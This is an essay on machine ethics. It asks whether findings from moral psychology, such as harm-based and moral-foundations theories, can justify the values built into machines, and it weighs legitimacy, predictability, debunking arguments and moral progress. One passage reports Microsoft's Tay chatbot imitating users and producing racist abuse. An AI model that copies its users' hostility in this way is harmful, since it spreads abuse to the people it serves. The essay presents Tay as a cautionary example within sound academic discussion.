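The harm argument needs a stronger addition:

1. People judge right and wrong only by the harm they perceive.
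2. Machines should give weight to the considerations by which people judge, and to nothing else.
3. Therefore machines should prevent what people perceive as harm, and need do no more.

The harm argument's conclusion is now about perceived harm, which differs from actual harm whenever people overlook a victim or imagine one. A designer who wants machines to prevent actual harm can't derive that goal from a theory of how people perceive harm.

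Perhaps the designer could assume a moral framework and use data about people to fill in the details. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that this only moves the gap between fact and norm. That is true, but every design has a normative premise somewhere. The objection is therefore a reason to state the premise openly, so that other people can dispute it, but not a reason to prefer one design to another.

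Kim and colleagues give two reasons for rejecting the premise that machines ought to have our values. Most people cheat a little, and machines that copied them would do damage. People also don't want to have all the values they observe in others. These are good objections to copying people's behaviour but weaker objections to copying their judgements, since people who cheat usually condemn cheating. But judgements can also go badly wrong. Kim and colleagues cite Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

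### Legitimacy, predictability and reliable intuitions

A more promising premise is that a machine serving people who disagree about morality can't legitimately impose its makers' morality on them. *Aligning artificial intelligence with moral intuitions* (Cecchini, Pflanzer and Dubljević, 2024) adds the practical reason that people may refuse to use machines whose goals conflict with their own moral views.

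This is a good argument for consulting people, but it doesn't show that machines should respect every foundation. Citizens who judge one another by purity might still agree that a machine should ignore it. The premise also makes the dispute between the two psychological theories less important, because a designer would have the same reason to consult people if everybody judged by harm but disagreed about who suffers.

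A designer cannot avoid imposing some moral principles on users. Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu have proposed an "artificial moral advisor", software that would advise users according to their own declared values, within limits set by experts. In *Artificial Moral Advisors*, Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022) point out that choosing these limits means favouring some moral principles without any consensus on them. For instance, a rule against racial discrimination could conflict with a user's wish to support minority-owned businesses.

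Another possible standard is that machines should act as their users expect. Kenward and Sinclair (2021), in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster*, cite evidence that people trust systems that consistently make the decisions they expect, and prefer machines whose moral judgements match their own. If machines should meet users' expectations, psychology matters a great deal, because designers should build in whichever theory best predicts what users will think.

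A machine can be predictable without sharing anybody's morality. A cash machine, for example, refuses anyone without the right PIN, however good their reason for wanting money. A machine can also be predictably cruel, so predictability can't be the whole standard. Liu and colleagues add that one person's moral values vary with time and context, so a machine tuned to a user's answers in January may surprise the same user in June. People also don't always expect the same behaviour from a machine as from a person.

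The most ambitious premise is that people's considered intuitions are reliable evidence of what is right. Kim and colleagues describe a system by Susan Leigh Anderson and Michael Anderson that learns a general principle from professional ethicists' judgements of particular cases. The Andersons follow the philosopher W. D. Ross, who thought the convictions of thoughtful people are the data of ethics, just as sense perceptions are the data of natural science. If he was correct, a survey of moral judgements provides evidence of what is right as well as a record of opinion.

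Kim and colleagues doubt that facts about moral judgement can set a standard for machines, because irrelevant details of a situation can sway moral intuitions and because professional ethicists' intuitions differ little from everyone else's. The evidence about irrelevant details is less damaging than it sounds. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) examined studies that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong had cited to show that the order or wording of a dilemma affects people's answers. In the vast majority of these studies, the average answer did not change, and where it did, it usually stayed on the same side of the scale. May (2019) also defends moral knowledge more broadly, arguing that reasoning is foundational to moral thought.

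Moral intuitions may deserve some trust in general, but that doesn't mean every kind does. Critics most often question intuitions about purity.

### Debunking purity, and perhaps care

To debunk a belief, in the sense philosophers use here, is to show that people hold it for bad reasons. Kumar and May give the general form of the argument, which in plain words is:

1. Beliefs of a certain kind rest mainly on a certain psychological process.
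2. That process is a poor guide to right and wrong.
3. Therefore those beliefs are unjustified.

The second line is normative, so the argument doesn't derive a norm from facts alone. It also doesn't show that the beliefs are false, since somebody can believe something true for a bad reason.

Kelly's *Selective Debunking Arguments, Folk Psychology, and Empirical Moral Psychology* applies an argument of this form to disgust. On his account, disgust combines a mechanism that evolved to keep people from eating poison with one that evolved to protect them from parasites and infection. Both later evolved to support social norms and group boundaries as well. Disgust is overcautious, which makes sense when meat may be spoiled, because refusing a good meal does less harm than eating a bad one. In moral matters the same caution produces irrational fears of taint, and disgust can make it easier to dehumanise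 people. Kelly concludes that disgust never justifies a moral judgement, though a judgement that comes with disgust may have some other justification.

A pluralist can reply that care has an evolutionary origin too. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* points out that ancestors who believed they should look after their offspring would have left more descendants whether or not the belief was true. If that kind of origin discredits purity, it seems to discredit care as well. The philosopher Guy Kahane, whom Kumar and May quote, thinks evolutionary debunking is all-or-nothing for this reason. Care can also be triggered by mistake. The foundation theorists' own examples of what triggers it today include cartoon characters, which can't suffer.

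Kelly answers that an evolutionary explanation is not debunking in itself and that the details of each mechanism matter, but he admits that he can't say in general what makes a mechanism "problematic". One plausible way to separate care from purity is to say that suffering is bad for whoever suffers, whereas contamination that makes nobody ill is bad for no one. But this is a moral judgement, and anyone who accepts it already has a reason to discount purity without appealing to the history of disgust.

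The argument's opening premise, that people condemn impure acts mainly out of disgust, also conflicts with dyadic morality. Gray's group thinks people condemn these acts mainly because they perceive harm. A harm theorist who wants machines to ignore purity should argue instead that the perceived harm isn't real, which one can often check.

Kumar and May think that sweeping debunking arguments, among which they count Kelly's, fail because either the process they criticise isn't clearly a bad guide or it isn't the main basis of the beliefs. They recommend narrower arguments that look for cases where people fail to treat like cases alike. Suppose a patient refuses to let a care robot wash him because it has just washed somebody with a disfiguring skin condition. He agrees that the robot is clean, that the condition isn't infectious and that he wouldn't mind if the other patient looked healthy.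 By his own standards he has no good reason to refuse. Another patient who wants the robot to cover her while it washes her may also be expressing a concern with purity. This argument doesn't apply to her request, but a designer who deleted purity from the list would exclude it along with his refusal.

### Whose perception of harm

A harm standard does not spare the designer these difficulties, because people perceive harm differently. Liberals and conservatives, for example, disagree about who is vulnerable to it.

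Suppose a guest is in the kitchen when the owner tells a household robot to boil a live lobster. On a scale from 0 to 1, the owner puts the lobster's capacity to suffer at 0 and the guest puts it at 0.8. The robot would boil the lobster if it went by the owner's perception and would probably refuse if it went by the guest's. It could use the average, 0.4, but neither person believes that, and counting the two views equally is itself a moral choice. The robot could instead rely on what biologists know about lobsters. That may well be the best option, but the standard would then be actual harm, and evidence about how people perceive harm would no longer support that standard.

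People who agreed about the lobster could still disagree about what to do about harm. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a utilitarian adds up the harm to everyone affected, a Kantian refuses to use a person merely as a means whatever the total, and a virtue ethicist asks what a compassionate agent would do. All three care about harm, but they might well give different instructions to a care robot that could relieve three patients' pain by withholding a fourth patient's medicine.

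A harm standard therefore brings back disagreement about whose view counts and how to weigh it, even if it removes loyalty and purity from the list of moral concerns. One advantage is that anyone who objects to a machine's conduct has to name a victim, and others can then ask whether that victim exists and suffered.

### Present consensus and moral progress

Kenward and Sinclair argue that designers would slow moral progress if they avoided choosing a moral standard by encoding whatever most people already accept. Progress has usually come from minorities who persuaded a majority through reasoned argument, example and self-sacrifice. When people leave moral decisions to a machine, reformers can no longer influence some of those decisions. Kenward and Sinclair compare the danger to "frozen accidents" in English employment law, where rules written for masters and servants survived into an age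 of employers and employees, partly because later law built on them.

This objection depends on an idea of progress, and theirs is modest. They count a change in values as progress if it makes catastrophic suffering much less likely without a corresponding increase in human rights violations. Their main example is the environment. People tend not to see a problem as morally urgent when it is distant in time and space and nobody intends it. Dyadic morality predicts this, and a machine that judged by perceived harm would presumably underrate the same problems.

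Encoding more progressive values causes other problems. Many different sets of values would count as progress, so the engineers would have to pick one, and their choice would lack even the rough democratic legitimacy of prevailing norms. People might also reject a machine that preaches, because they tend to belittle anyone who seems to claim the moral high ground and to discount the views of outsiders, which a machine would be. Kenward and Sinclair conclude that machine ethics faces problems whether engineers encode prevailing norms or more progressive values.

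They acknowledge that they knew of no research directly testing these reactions to machines, and that few machines were making moral decisions in 2021. Since then, Kierans and colleagues have reported that users increasingly rely on language models for moral advice, and cited evidence that people perceive the models' moral expertise as comparable to expert ethicists'. This makes the worry about outsourced judgement more serious and the prediction of rejection less convincing. The dilemma is also less severe for a machine that tells users where people disagree instead of giving one verdict, although a robot that has to act can't always do that.

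### Copying people or anchoring machines

Kim and colleagues call alignment *mimetic* when a machine imitates what people do, prefer or say, and *anchored* when its behaviour depends on values worth having for their own sake, such as honesty or health. A mimetic machine would be as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except in familiar cases, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

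Their cautionary example of mimetic alignment is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from the people who tweeted at it and soon produced racist abuse. A robot wheelchair did better when it learned from pedestrians to keep to the right, but its designers had trained it on well-behaved pedestrians, and it might have learned to jostle on a crowded New York street.

A model trained to reproduce people's ratings of the moral foundations is also mimetic. To use the foundations as anchors, a designer would have to claim that loyalty and purity are worth honouring in themselves. That claim isn't part of moral foundations theory, which only describes how people make moral judgements.

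Kim and colleagues favour a hybrid in which facts about people's values help a machine apply an anchored principle. One of their principles tests whether an agent's reasons for acting would still hold if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose a thief takes a watch from an open display because he wants it and can get away with it. If everyone did this, shops would lock up their watches and he couldn't get away with it, so the theft fails the test. Pushing into traffic without waiting for a gap can pass where drivers accept it and make room, but not where they don't. The machine has to know what local drivers think, but it doesn't treat their opinion as the moral standard.

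This seems the most sensible use of moral psychology in design, but it depends on which principle serves as the anchor. The household robot's task easily passes the test, because the floors would still get clean if everyone cleaned their bathrooms in private with old flags. A patriot would say that the test leaves out what matters. Kim and colleagues derive their principle from logic, not intuition, but anyone who chooses it as the anchor still takes sides against the patriot.

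### Filtering intuitions before using them

Cecchini and colleagues propose a hybrid that begins with people's intuitions, which they define as quick, effortless moral judgements that people hold with confidence, whether about a single case or a general principle. They prefer intuitions to ordinary preferences because they think that judging morally inclines people towards cooperative solutions. This claim relies on Curry's theory of morality as cooperation, which is contested.

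The method has three steps. First, researchers collect intuitions under conditions designed to reduce bias. They might warn participants that the framing of a question can mislead, tell them that the issue is controversial to reduce overconfidence, or show them images that run against racial stereotypes. Next, researchers look for reasons that would justify the intuitions, using both moral philosophy and psychological theories such as moral foundations theory and the agent-deed-consequence model. Finally, political institutions decide between the remaining views.

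Cecchini and colleagues expect some disagreements to survive the first two steps. They call a disagreement a "reasonable intuition conflict" if the two intuitions favour opposing cooperative views of an AI application, both are demonstrably unbiased, and good reasons support each. One of their examples is self-driving technology, where some people want public vehicles that reduce environmental damage and give everyone mobility regardless of income, while others value the freedom of owning a car. Cecchini and colleagues think the United States and the European Union might reasonably settle this differently.

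The method takes people's moral views seriously without treating all of them as equally good. Researchers, not the participants, articulate the reasons, which is an advantage if Haidt is right that people often invent reasons after they have made a judgement. However, confidence is a weaker guide than the paper suggests. The paper cites evidence that people seldom revise strong intuitions, but a prejudice can be just as stable.

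The method's results depend mostly on the filter used to remove biases. Critics can say that the method is circular, because researchers need moral norms to decide what counts as a bias. Cecchini and colleagues accept that they have to assume some norms, and choose those established in liberal democracy and scientific practice. By applying this filter, researchers may settle some disputes before politicians see them. For example, if researchers class a patriot's anger about the flag as group prejudice, they will try to reduce it at the start, whereas it may reach the final debate if they class it as loyalty.

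### What evaluators and designers have to assume

Kierans and colleagues distinguish two tasks that many tests of language models conflate. In the "moral value problem", a model must predict how a given population's judgements on a question will be distributed. In the "moral norm problem", it must reach a judgement on the question and justify it from the principles of a given moral theory. A model can succeed at either task and fail at the other. For example, a model that predicts exactly how many Americans would object to the flag may be unable to give a sound argument for or against using it.

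An evaluator who compares a model with a population needs only a weak normative premise, roughly that it is worth knowing where the two differ. An evaluator who treats a close match as a good score needs a stronger one. Kierans and colleagues criticise the LLM Ethics Benchmark of Jiao and colleagues (2025) for taking this step without defending it. The benchmark defines moral reasoning as weighing considerations and applying principles, but scores it by patterns in the moral foundations, which don't specify how to apply anything.

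A designer needs more than the weak premise. To build either psychological theory into a machine, the designer must assume that the machine ought to act on the concerns the theory describes, and decide whose version of them it should use and which should take priority when they conflict. Predictability and the reliability of intuitions each support part of this. Legitimacy supports deciding the rest through a fair procedure. Psychologists can tell the participants what people care about and whom they see as vulnerable, but can't decide for them what the machine should do.
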